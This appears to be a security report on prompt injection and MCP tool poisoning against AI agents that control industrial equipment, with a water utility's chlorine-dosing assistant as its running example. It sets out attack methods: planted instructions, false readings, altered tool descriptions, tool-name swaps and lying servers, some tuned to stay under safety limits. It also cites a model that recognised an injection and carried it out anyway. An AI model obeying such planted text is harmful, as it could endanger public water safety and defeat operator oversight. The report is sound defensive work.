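| The same instructions, with a reminder after the document | 10.8% | 32.5% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% |
| A second model call that judges the action without seeing the document | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Blocking the configuration tool completely | 5.0% | 5.0% |
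| Checking a trusted approval record before any change | 0% | 0% |

Blunt attacks still worked in two thirds of the unprotected trials, so the claim that they now fail is true of only some models. Plausible text succeeded more often than blunt text against every defence that relied on a model's judgement, and almost three times as often when the prompt included safety instructions.

Blocking the configuration tool also blocked the change in all 30 trials where it was legitimate. The approval check allowed all 30 legitimate changes and stopped all 240 attacks. Shayoni and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that the check's true failure rate is below 1.58% for attacks like these. They assume that the attacker can forge an approval in a ticket but cannot alter the approval record itself.

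The benchmark ends at the first tool call, so it does not cover cases where an agent reads something harmless, calls a safe tool and finds the planted text in the result, which is how the calendar attack on Gemini began.

### Rates for stronger models

Most of these studies used small or old models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attacker had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

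The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use, but none involved industrial equipment.

A rate of 0.5% looks small, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

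1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once will often fail again, while an attacker who sees the results can improve it. The calculation still shows why a plant needs to limit how many chances an outsider gets. A stranger can easily make 200 attempts on an assistant that reads every incoming email. An assistant that reads only one laboratory report a week allows about 50 attempts a year, and only by someone who can alter the report.

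### Signs in a robot's view

Robots increasingly use vision-language models, which take in camera images as well as text. An attacker may need only a printed page in the camera's view to give such a model malicious input.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small robotic vehicle. They blocked its path with a second vehicle, so the right decision was to stop, and put up a printed sign telling it to proceed. They varied the lighting and positions. With GPT-4o choosing the command, the attack succeeded 88% of the time when the sign was on the second vehicle and 93% when it stood to one side. Without a sign, the model wrongly chose to proceed about 4% of the time. In one case, the model's explanation included the risk that the vehicle might collide with something, but the model still took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

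The researchers also simulated a drone choosing between two roofs for an emergency landing. It always chose the clear roof over the one covered in debris until they put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the roof with debris. The drone then chose that roof in 92% of runs.

Burbano and colleagues used a search program to choose the wording, colours and position of these signs, and they assumed that the attacker knew the model's standing instructions. In a set of landing images, the optimised signs succeeded 72.75% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 25.5% for plain black-and-white signs.

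Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed a less informed attacker, who doesn't know what the user has asked the model to do. Their method first selects text that models reliably read and follow, then looks for a place where the model is likely to notice it. On a ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded more than 80% of the time despite motion blur, rotated text, and changes in distance and lighting.

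Simple handmade notes can work too, if they sound official. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed the workspace of a robot arm tasked with sorting fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They put one of 20 attack notes, or a harmless one, on the table and asked three models to plan the arm's next action. In 5,670 trials, including those with the harmless note, the attack notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

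Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as one naming a default basket for fruit, never worked. Notes presented as coming from an operator, a safety procedure or the control system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the task. Clearer instructions did not help these two models. Gemini's overall failure rate rose from 21.3% with a simpler command to 41.2% when the command spelled out the full sorting rule, partly because the notes could then replace that rule.

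The researchers also recorded whether each model mentioned the note when explaining its plan. It did so in 99.9% of successful attacks, which allowed them to split the success rate into two parts:

P(success) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

For GPT-4o this gives 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27, and for Qwen 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05. Qwen mentioned the notes less often and usually refused to follow those it did mention, and the refusals account for more of the difference.

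Covering all text in the image before the model saw it stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a warehouse robot from reading shelf labels or a laboratory robot from reading bottle labels. The researchers tested only the plans and never moved the arm. On a real arm, a force limit or a light curtain might stop a dangerous movement, but neither would stop the arm from putting a part in the wrong bin.

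Several robots may also share one model. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated household robots in a kitchen, where a single model call chose the next action for every robot. Text that entered through one robot's observations could affect the others' actions. Attacks succeeded less often when each robot had its own model call, but some still worked. The researchers inserted the attack text directly instead of having a camera read it, so they describe their success rates as an upper bound.

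### Instructions and false facts

The hidden line in the salary letter was an order, so a model that never followed orders from documents would have written the summary and left the pump alone. That rule would not have stopped the "Safe to land" sign, because the sign made a false statement about the roof rather than giving an order, and the drone's task required it to find a safe roof.

The difference matters because a model can follow its user's instructions exactly and still act on a false fact. Suppose the water utility tells its dosing assistant to keep chlorine at 0.8 milligrams per litre and make up any shortfall. The water is already at 0.8, but someone has altered the laboratory's report to show 0.2. The assistant adds 0.6, and the true level rises to about 1.4. If the next report contains the same false figure, the assistant adds another 0.6 and the level rises to about 2.0.

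| Planted text | Would it still mislead a model that ignored every planted order? |
|---|---|
| Hidden line in a PDF ordering a pump to start | No |
| Calendar title ordering the windows to open | No |
| Ticket claiming that a manager approved a change | Yes, unless the model or another program checks the approval elsewhere |
| "Safe to land" sign on a roof covered in debris | Yes, if the model trusts the sign more than the rest of the image |
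| False laboratory result | Yes |

Many attacks combine a false claim with an instruction. One notice in the experiments by Nagaraja and colleagues claims that the refrigerator is leaking coolant and tells the robots to put the food in the bin. A robot that disregarded the order could still conclude that the refrigerator was unsafe. In the falsification attacks that worked so well for Watson and colleagues, the planted text likewise told the model that a figure was wrong and needed changing. That resembles an ordinary correction, which may be why even Claude Sonnet accepted it in 45% of trials.

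*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls the use of misleading data "judgment manipulation" and proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the parts of the data relevant to its task. This would exclude a note about pumps in a salary letter, but not a false chlorine reading, because the reading is the most relevant part of the report.

Defences that look for instructions in text will therefore miss some of the most dangerous inputs. Watson and colleagues suggest comparing several sources of truth. The utility, for example, could check the laboratory's figure against an online chlorine sensor, so that an attacker would have to falsify both consistently. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative AI makes this easier, because it can produce fake sensor data that agrees with the physics of the process and passes ordinary anomaly checks.

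False readings could mislead operators and PLCs long before anyone connected a language model to a plant. But a PLC takes readings only from the inputs its engineers configured, while an agent can also take them from an email, a scanned form or a contractor's note.

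## Tracing attacks that come from a tool provider

A tool provider is whoever writes, hosts or updates a tool that the agent can call. A malicious PDF emailed by a stranger works only if the agent opens it, whereas a tool provider's text reaches the model before the user types anything. The provider's code also handles the agent's calls and composes the replies.

The attacker may be the provider, one of its employees or someone who has broken into its systems. Some attacks from this position succeed even when the model makes no mistakes, while others work only if the model follows instructions in text it should have ignored.

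### Instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named tool poisoning and warned that it could make agents leak data or take unauthorised actions. At the water utility, the provider of the weather-forecast server could use it to make the agent raise the chlorine dose.

1. The host connects to the weather server and copies its tool descriptions into the context, next to the description of the utility's own dosing tool.
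2. One description mentions, correctly, that chlorine breaks down faster in warm water. It then instructs the model to add 0.5 milligrams per litre to every dose during the summer.
3. An operator asks the assistant to set the usual dose of 0.8.
4. The model calls the utility's dosing tool with a value of 1.3.
5. The dosing server receives a well-formed request with a valid token and writes the value. The PLC applies it unless its engineers set a lower limit.

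The agent never calls the weather tool, so the weather server's log shows nothing unusual. Cutting that server off from the control network would not help, because the harmful command comes from the agent. An operator who sees a confirmation box could notice that 1.3 is not the number they requested, but the agent might explain that warm water needs more chlorine, which sounds reasonable.

### How often models obey

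MCPTox, the first systematic benchmark for this attack, appeared in August 2025. It has 1,497 malicious test cases built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. MCPTox tested 20 agents and reported attack success rates of up to 72.8%.

MCPTox counts an attack as successful once the model produces the harmful tool call, even if no software carries it out. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, published in November 2026, reports tests in which the tools actually ran. Each test connected an agent to an honest server, which offered five tools for handling files and web requests, and a malicious one, which supplied the poisoned definitions. The researchers hid a secret in a file, gave the agent a harmless task and watched for attempts to read the file or contact an address they controlled.

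Researchers tested combinations of 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 agent frameworks (software packages that connect models to tools). The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 combinations that gave a usable result. That figure includes every case where the agent issued the attacker's tool call, but the secret reached the researchers' server in 255 cases.

The average hides very large differences between models:

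| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

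The choice of framework usually made little difference, with attacks succeeding between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12. None of the 12 deliberately checks tool descriptions. The researchers sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, which develops the most widely downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library should pass the information on unchanged. Microsoft and the German company deepset both treat connected MCP servers as trusted. In practice, the plant's operator must therefore decide which servers to trust.

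A plant should also be careful about relying on the lowest rates in the table. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 3.6% in these tests, but *MCP-ITP* reports that it failed in 66.0% of a set of MCPTox cases. The two tests differ in several ways, including how they count success. One likely reason for the gap is that the attacks in the November study mostly aimed to make models send secrets to an outside address, which models may have learned to recognise as theft. An instruction to add 0.5 milligrams of chlorine looks more like ordinary engineering advice. The November study also reused published attack techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar text.

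### Wording found by trial and error

An attacker can also use other models to find effective wording for a poisoned description. In *MCP-ITP*, one model wrote five versions, a second judged whether each looked malicious, and a third simulated the victim's agent. The first model then used the results to improve the best version, for up to three rounds.

The aim was to make an ordinary request trigger a different, more powerful tool while the poisoned tool stayed unused. In one example, a user asks the agent to read a file and the agent alters a private login key instead. At the utility, the equivalent would be an operator asking for the current chlorine level and the agent changing the dose.

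The researchers compared their descriptions with the handwritten ones in MCPTox, using the 548 cases where the poisoned tool is meant to stay unused. The new descriptions raised the attack success rate from 48.2% to 84.2% with GPT-3.5-turbo and from 44.8% to 78.4% with DeepSeek-V3. One automated scanner flagged at most 1% of the new descriptions as malicious, while a second method flagged 22% to 31%.

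All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so the attack success rates probably overstate the danger to the best current models. But one result suggests that greater ability can make the problem worse. Attacks on Qwen3-32b succeeded 28.8% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 69.9% with it on. Models that reasoned more were less likely to ignore the poisoned text and use the right tool.

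### Tools that change after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA cites, in which the poisoned tool description appeared only after the user had approved the tool. The tool was advertised as returning a fact of the day, but its later description instructed the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history.

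The user still had to confirm each message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". The chat history was on the same line, so far to the right that the user had to scroll to see it. A command to a dosing tool is much shorter, so a plant can show all of it, but this helps only if the operator knows the correct value.

Some MCP clients show users a tool's description at installation but do not tell them when it changes. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a company approves a third-party tool that its invoice-handling agent uses to check supplier details, and an attacker later adds hidden instructions to the tool's description. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent sends financial records to the tool along with the question. The tool returns a plausible answer, so the analyst notices nothing. The Hacker News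 (2026) notes that the example shows a pattern and does not describe a real victim.

A real campaign used the same method in August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered two harmless text tools. After a client made three tool calls, the server began returning instructions for the agent to search for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide the search from the user.

The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing changes to other people's software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One account submitted 23 proposals in 74 minutes, most of which would have added the server to a project's settings. When Fogel's company, Pillar Security, reviewed the proposals, no project had merged any of them through GitHub's usual process, and Fogel names no victims.

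Because of the three-call delay, an engineer who connected the server, read its descriptions and tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong. A hostile weather server could wait much longer, perhaps until the first heatwave. Invariant Labs points out that an attacker can also limit the change to a short period or to certain users, so the utility might receive a description that no other customer sees. Comparing each description with the approved copy would reveal the change, but not new code on the provider's own server.

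### Two tools with one name

An attacker can also offer a tool under the name of one the agent already trusts. If the fake tool replaces the real one in the list, the model may be unable to choose correctly.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WebMCP, a protocol through which websites offer tools to AI agents. The attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. The researchers gave agents four tasks, including sending a sales report and updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and sent it data from the task.

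| Attack | Average for two older models | Average for three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Register a fake tool before the real one, under the same name | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the real tool and register a fake one under its name | 100% | 94% |
| Add a tool whose description presents it as a required step | 74% | 59% |

The newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were somewhat better at resisting a misleading description than the older ones (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but attacks that swapped the tool succeeded almost as often against them. The researchers stopped those attacks with a rule outside the model that rejected a second tool with the same name from a different source.

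In a separate test, the second attack, replacing the real tool, worked every time if the attacker made the swap before the agent started, but never at three later points. The swaps also tended to break the user's task, and agents finished only 17% to 18% of tasks in those tests. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of their fake tools. An attacker who knew how the real tool normally replied could return a convincing result and let the task continue.

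The same study found that a label can mislead a model. In one test, a plausible name and a read-only label were enough to make agents use the malicious tool in 87% of runs, though a similar attack worked only 6% of the time in another test. The label is only a claim by the tool's provider and does not prevent the tool from changing anything.

These experiments used browser tools, but ordinary MCP servers can also have colliding tool names. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 14 of the 45 attacks reused a trusted tool's name. The Pydantic AI framework blocked all 14 because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, although its developers did not design that rule as a defence against poisoning.

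Suppose the spare-parts server at the utility offers a tool with the same name as the utility's dosing tool, and the host keeps only the parts server's version. When the assistant tries to raise a low dose, the command goes to the parts supplier, which returns a message confirming the change. The supplier cannot operate the chlorine pump, so the water still has too little chlorine, but the operator believes the problem is solved.

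### Replies that carry instructions

A tool's reply also enters the agent's context, so a provider can put malicious instructions in the reply and keep the tool's description harmless. Because the provider sees each request before replying, the weather server could return ordinary forecasts for months and add an instruction only when a request mentions the treatment works.

An uncompromised tool can also return a poisoned reply. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs sent the victim a message without using a malicious server. When the agent listed the victim's chats, the trusted server returned that message with the rest, and the agent leaked the victim's contacts. The text from the first experiment did not work when it arrived in a tool's output. The researchers had to make it look as if one chat record had ended and something else had begun, and they found the attack slightly harder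 than poisoning a tool description. They suggest that developers may train models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions.

The NSA warns that one agent's output can become another agent's input, which lets poisoned text spread. If the utility used one agent to summarise forecasts and another to set doses, an instruction in a forecast might survive in the summary. The second agent might then trust the instruction more because it came from another of the utility's agents instead of an outside company.

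### Tools that come between other tools

A malicious tool can also get an agent to call it by being presented as a help to another tool. *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues, studies tools presented as preparing another tool's input or checking its output. The agent then calls the malicious tool just before or after the trusted one, so the malicious tool's provider can collect or change the data that passes between the two tools.

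The researchers described one of their tools as a format checker for financial data. The agent called it after fetching a share price, and the tool returned the price with 10% added. The researchers described another tool as a way to convert company names into stock-market symbols. GPT-4o-mini could do this without the tool, but it used the tool whenever it was available.

To measure how common the weakness is, Li and colleagues built a program that designs a malicious companion for any given tool and tests it with an agent, mainly using GPT-4o. They ran it on 66 real tools from two popular frameworks, making five attempts at each kind of attack.

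| Result in at least one of five attempts | Share of the 66 tools |
|---|---|
| The agent called the malicious tool before or after the real one | 75% |
| The malicious tool collected data from the task | 72% |
| The malicious tool changed the real tool's input or result | 68% |

These figures count a tool as vulnerable if even one of five attempts succeeded, so they don't measure how often an attack would work. For tools in one of the two frameworks, GPT-4o called the malicious companion tool first in 75.2% of attempts, compared with 25.9% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues found that the weaker model often failed to understand how the two tools worked together.

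Four existing defences made little difference in tests on ten tools. The agent called the malicious tool first in 78% of attempts without a defence and in 60% to 77% with one. Most such defences look for suspicious instructions or for data that does not belong in the task, so they have very little to detect when a tool offers to convert a number and then returns a number.

At the utility, a third-party server could convert laboratory results into the units that the dosing tool expects. The assistant would read the laboratory's report, pass the figure to the converter and use whatever came back. If the converter returned a wrong figure, the dose would be wrong even though the laboratory, the report and the dosing tool were all sound.

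### False readings and altered commands

If an agent already depends on a provider's tool, the provider can attack it without influencing its choices. The tool can accept a correct request and do something else, or return a false result. The best-known real incident of this kind involved email.

In September 2025, the security company Koi found that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was copying its users' emails to an outside address. Someone had taken the code of the real MCP server from Postmark, an email delivery service, and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Fifteen versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the attacker.

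The package contained nothing meant to persuade the model. The agent called the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and reported success. The agent had no information about the extra recipient and, as Koi puts it, saw only "a functioning email tool".

The scale of the attack is uncertain. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guesses that 20% of these were in active use, representing about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, so 3,000 to 15,000 messages would have been copied daily. Koi also suggests that users had built up trust in the package over a long period. However, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17, which leaves only two days of harmless versions. The developer removed the package from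 npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

The same method would work on a chlorine reading. Suppose the utility buys an online chlorine sensor, and the assistant reads it through a server that the sensor's manufacturer hosts. As before, when the reading is below 0.8 milligrams per litre, the assistant adds enough chlorine to make up the difference. Someone then changes the server so that it reports every reading 0.4 milligrams per litre too low.

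| | True level | Reported level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.8 | 0.4 | Adds 0.4 |
| After the correction | 1.2 | 0.8 | Nothing |

If the true level is L, the assistant adds 0.8 − (L − 0.4), so the water always ends up at

L + 0.8 − (L − 0.4) = 1.2

A constant error of 0.4 is harder to notice than the laboratory report that always showed 0.2 however much chlorine the assistant added, because the reading still responds to each dose as expected and settles on the target. The attacker could also increase the error by 0.01 a day, reaching 0.4 after 40 days without a sudden change for the operators to see.

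As with the false laboratory report, the assistant made no mistake, because a perfect model with the same information would have done the same. A more capable model might notice crude falsification, such as a level that falls whenever the dose rises, but no model can detect that a plausible number is false without something to compare it with.

Altered commands create a similar problem. The utility's engineers wrote the dosing server, but it may include code from an outside library. An attacker who changed that library could make the server write 1.2 when the assistant requests 0.8, then return a message confirming 0.8. If the assistant checks the setting through the same server, it can receive the same false value. A measurement that reaches the operators by another route would show the difference.

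The main studies of tool attacks did not test false sensor readings. *Les Dissonances* comes closest with its inflated share price, which shows that an agent will pass on a number that a tool has changed. How much a false reading could affect a real process would depend on the PLC's limits and on who else measures the water.

### Whether an attack has reached physical equipment

None of the incidents that Koi, Fogel and the NSA describe reached physical equipment. The postmark-mcp package copied emails, Deadbugz targeted keys and credentials, and the WhatsApp attack was a demonstration by researchers.

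Those accounts mostly concern office and programming tools, so they don't rule out such attacks on plants. An attack on a plant might also be hard to recognise. If a technician's hand-held meter showed chlorine at 1.2 while the control-room screen showed 0.8, the technician would probably suspect the sensor first, and might replace it before anyone checked the server that supplied its readings.

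## Checking whether conventional industrial security covers these attacks

Before AI agents were connected to them, industrial plants already had layered networks, limits on what each account could do, requirements for suppliers and independent safety systems. Each of these controls checks something specific, such as where a message comes from or whether a pressure is too high. A control protects an agent only if the attacker has to change something the control checks.

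The water utility's dosing assistant provides four cases for testing the controls:

1. A hidden instruction: a contractor's maintenance note includes a line telling any AI assistant to raise the chlorine dose.
2. A false fact: an altered laboratory report gives the chlorine level as 0.2 milligrams per litre when it is really 0.8.
3. A poisoned tool description: the weather server tells the model to add 0.5 to every dose.
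4. A lying tool server: the sensor manufacturer's server reports every reading 0.4 too low.

Suppose the assistant runs at level 3 of the Purdue model, among the site-wide systems. Emails reach it from level 4 through the buffer network, and it sends dose settings to the utility's own MCP server in the SCADA system at level 2. The utility's engineers have approved all these connections.

### Network layers, zones and conduits

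Purdue segmentation protects equipment from attackers who have to cross the network to reach it. Firewalls between the levels allow only listed connections, so someone who takes over an office computer cannot send commands to a PLC. A firewall checks a message's source, destination and protocol, and some industrial firewalls also check what kind of command it contains. None of these checks would detect an instruction to a language model in the text of a maintenance note.

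Segmentation still limits what an attacker can do through the agent. The weather server cannot contact a PLC directly, and the assistant can reach only the systems on its list. But many plants have less separation than this. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports research by the security company Forescout, which also found that OT devices often share segments with other company equipment. On a shared segment, an attacker who took over the assistant's server might reach machines that the assistant was not meant to control.

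IEC 62443, the main international standards series for industrial security, uses a more flexible method. Engineers define the system they want to protect, group assets with similar security needs into zones, and list the conduits, or permitted connections, between them. They then give each zone and conduit a target security level, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). The requirements fall into seven groups: identification and authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability.

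Two of the detailed requirements come close to covering these attacks. The first requires the control system to check the syntax, length and content of any input that affects the process. A dose of 1.3 passes this check because it is a number in the permitted range. The second restricts "mobile code", such as scripts embedded in documents. A hidden instruction is similar to a script because it also arrives as content and causes a program to act, but a filter that removes scripts from a PDF would not remove an instruction written in English.

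The assistant reads office email and commands the dosing equipment, so it isn't obvious which zone it belongs to. Engineers have to justify a conduit that brings in outside email if they put it in the dosing zone, or one that carries setpoints to the plant if they put it in the office zone. Either way, the method leads them to the right connection, but they will see the danger only if they recognise that text in an email can affect the process.

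IEC's specification for internet-connected industrial devices (IEC, 2025) extends the standard's zones and conduits beyond physical networks to include virtual ones. A utility could treat the assistant's context as a virtual zone and trust it no more than the least trusted text inside it. Once the assistant had opened the contractor's email, its setpoints would need the same checks as setpoints from the contractor.

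### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway is hardware that physically limits data to one direction, often with a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other. Plants use these gateways to copy historian data to the business network. If the assistant is on the receiving side, it cannot send a command back through the gateway, whatever it has read.

This is the strongest conventional protection against all four attacks, but it limits the assistant to giving advice. An operator who trusts that advice might still type in the wrong dose. Some sites also install a second gateway that points inwards, for example to deliver production schedules. If the utility used one to deliver setpoints, the gateway would let harmful setpoints through along with correct ones.

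### Suppliers, accounts and input checks

IEC 62443 has separate parts for companies that install or maintain control systems and for companies that make the products. Product suppliers must follow a secure development process, manage the risks of third-party components and deliver updates securely. If the sensor manufacturer met these requirements, an attacker would find it harder to alter its server. The requirements would protect less against a dishonest manufacturer, because an assessor examines the product and how the company develops it, not each reading the server later sends.

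The weather company is a harder case. It doesn't sell industrial equipment, and if its MCP server is free, the utility's purchasing staff may never hear of it. The server's tool description can also change without a new software release, so a review of each release would miss the change. The NSA's recommendations for MCP, such as keeping an inventory of servers, deal with these problems more directly.

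Role-based access control gives permissions to roles, such as operator or maintenance engineer, and assigns each account to a role. When a command arrives, the system checks whether the account's role permits it. The assistant's account has permission to change the dose, so the command passes in all four cases. The control can still prevent the assistant from stopping a PLC or changing an alarm.

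Agents fit less neatly into roles than people do. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, notes that conventional security relies on defined roles, whereas agents can change theirs. Belliardi is secretary of the committee responsible for IEC 62443 but was giving personal opinions. The dosing assistant might summarise maintenance notes in the morning and set doses in the afternoon. If it uses one account for both jobs, an attacker who writes an instruction into a maintenance note can use the assistant's permission to set doses.

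NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Rev. 3), a collection of advice from the US standards institute, came out in 2023, 14 months before Anthropic released MCP. Its advice on network design emphasises segmentation and separation, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published focusing on expansion in scope*. The guide also adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to industrial systems, with different sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

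Sorting systems by impact would help if the utility counted the assistant as part of the dosing system, because the assistant would then need the same strict controls as the equipment it commands. One control in NIST's catalogue calls for checking that each input has the expected format, length and range. This check could reject a chlorine reading of −5 but would accept a false reading of 0.2. It would be little use for maintenance notes, which can legitimately contain almost any sentence.

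### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system reacts to the state of the process, so it doesn't matter whether a fault, a mistake or an attack caused the danger. Suppose the utility's safety system has its own chlorine sensor and stops the dosing pump when the level exceeds 4 milligrams per litre. With the altered laboratory report, the assistant adds 0.6 each time it reads the same false figure. After n reports, the level is

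0.8 + 0.6n

Five reports bring it to 3.8, and the sixth would bring it to 4.4, so the safety system stops the pump during the sixth correction. The weather server's instruction leads to a dose of 1.3, and the sensor server's false readings lead to a level of 1.2. Neither attack reaches the limit, and an attacker who knows the limit can stay below it.

An attacker could also try to keep the chlorine level too low. If the manufacturer's server reported every reading 0.6 too high, the assistant would receive a reading of 0.8 when the true level was 0.2, and would add nothing. The safety system would not react unless it also had a lower limit.

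Engineers usually choose safety limits by analysing equipment failures and operator errors. But an attacker can combine changes that are unlikely to happen together by accident, such as raising a chemical dose while slowing the pump that dilutes it. The combination might be dangerous even when each value alone is acceptable.

The protection also depends on the safety system being independent. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to reach the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The utility's safety system would lose its independence if the assistant could change the safety limits or if the safety system took readings from the manufacturer's server.

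### ATT&CK for ICS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against industrial control systems. Security teams use it to plan tests, decide what to monitor and describe incidents. A team that relies on it may overlook attacks it doesn't describe.

The catalogue describes the later part of these attacks well, listing techniques for changing a control parameter, sending false measurements and compromising a supplier's products. ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers the earlier part, in which a model reads planted text and follows its instructions. A team needs both catalogues to describe how the contractor's note changes the dose.

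Detection rules can miss the connection too. They often flag unauthorised changes by looking for commands from an unfamiliar computer or at an unusual time, but the assistant routinely changes the dose from a familiar computer.

### Results for the four attacks

The table shows how each control performs when the utility applies it in the usual way, to its equipment, network and accounts. "Stops" means the agent's command cannot reach the equipment. "Limits" means the control makes harm smaller or less likely, and "does not see" means the control doesn't check what the attacker changed.

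| Control | Hidden instruction | False fact | Poisoned tool description | Lying tool server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue segmentation | Limits: the agent can reach only listed systems | Does not see: the wrong dose takes the normal route | Limits: the weather server cannot reach the PLC itself | Does not see: the reading uses an approved connection |
| IEC 62443 zones and conduits | Limits: only approved kinds of command can pass | Does not see: the figure has a valid format | Limits: only approved kinds of command can pass | Does not see: a known server sends a valid number |
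| IEC 62443 supplier requirements | Does not see: they cover the contractor's work, not the wording of notes | Does not see: the laboratory doesn't supply control systems | Does not see: the weather company is usually outside their scope | Limits: secure development makes a break-in less likely |
| NIST SP 800-82 Rev. 3 | Limits: segmentation reduces what the agent can reach | Does not see: 0.2 is a valid reading | Limits: segmentation reduces what the agent can reach | Does not see: the false readings are in range |
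| Role-based access | Limits: the agent's role excludes other equipment | Does not see: the role includes dosing | Limits: the agent's role excludes other equipment | Does not see: the role includes dosing |
| One-way gateway, agent outside | Stops: the agent cannot send the order in | Stops: only a person can act on the false figure | Stops: the altered dose cannot reach the PLC | Stops: the agent cannot correct the dose itself |
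| Safety instrumented system | Limits: it stops the pump above 4 | Limits: it acts at the sixth false report | Limits: it caps the dose, but 1.3 passes | Limits: its own sensor is accurate, but 1.2 passes |
| ATT&CK for ICS | Does not see: it describes the changed dose, not the note | Does not see: it describes false signals, not false paperwork | Does not see: it describes altered products, not text written for a model | Limits: it helps staff recognise false readings |

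Conventional controls work best against attacks that make the agent act outside its job. If the contractor's note contained an instruction to stop a PLC, the permissions of the assistant's role could block it. The controls are least effective when the agent does its assigned job with a wrong number, as happens with the false laboratory report and the sensor server that returns false readings. Apart from the gateway and the safety system, almost nothing in the table affects those two attacks.

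### An approved command with an outside cause

The hidden instruction passes every checkpoint between the contractor's email and the chlorine pump:

1. The email arrives at level 4. The mail filter looks for malware and dangerous links and finds neither.
2. The assistant fetches the note through the buffer network. The firewall recognises both computers and the protocol.
3. The model reads the note and produces a tool call with a higher dose. No conventional control operates at this step.
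4. The assistant sends the call along the permitted conduit to the dosing server. The call is correctly formed and carries a valid token.
5. The dosing server confirms that the assistant's account may change the dose and that the value is in range.
6. The PLC receives the new setpoint from the SCADA system, as it does every day, and applies it.

Each check works as designed, because the message did come from the assistant and the assistant does have permission. But the contractor's text, which came from a less trusted zone, caused the command. When the setpoint reaches the dosing server, it looks exactly like one that an operator requested.

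Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has authority into using it. It also makes the word "unauthorised" harder to apply. Belliardi quotes a definition from the forthcoming edition of IEC 62443's introductory part, under which a secure system is free from unauthorised access and from unauthorised or accidental change. The assistant's access is authorised and its change to the dose was not accidental, yet nobody at the utility wanted the change. A plant that records only the account behind each command would probably classify the change as authorised.

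A contractor could also write a persuasive note asking an operator to raise the dose, and the firewall would not stop it. Plants have always relied on operators to judge a message before changing a setpoint. When an agent takes over that work, plants rely on the model's judgement instead. In the experiments, that judgement failed in under 1% to almost all of the attempts, depending on the model and the attack.

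### The December 2025 guidance

The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners place smaller predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. This placement describes typical use and doesn't prohibit a plant from running an agent with write access at level 2, though doing so would depart from the expected design.

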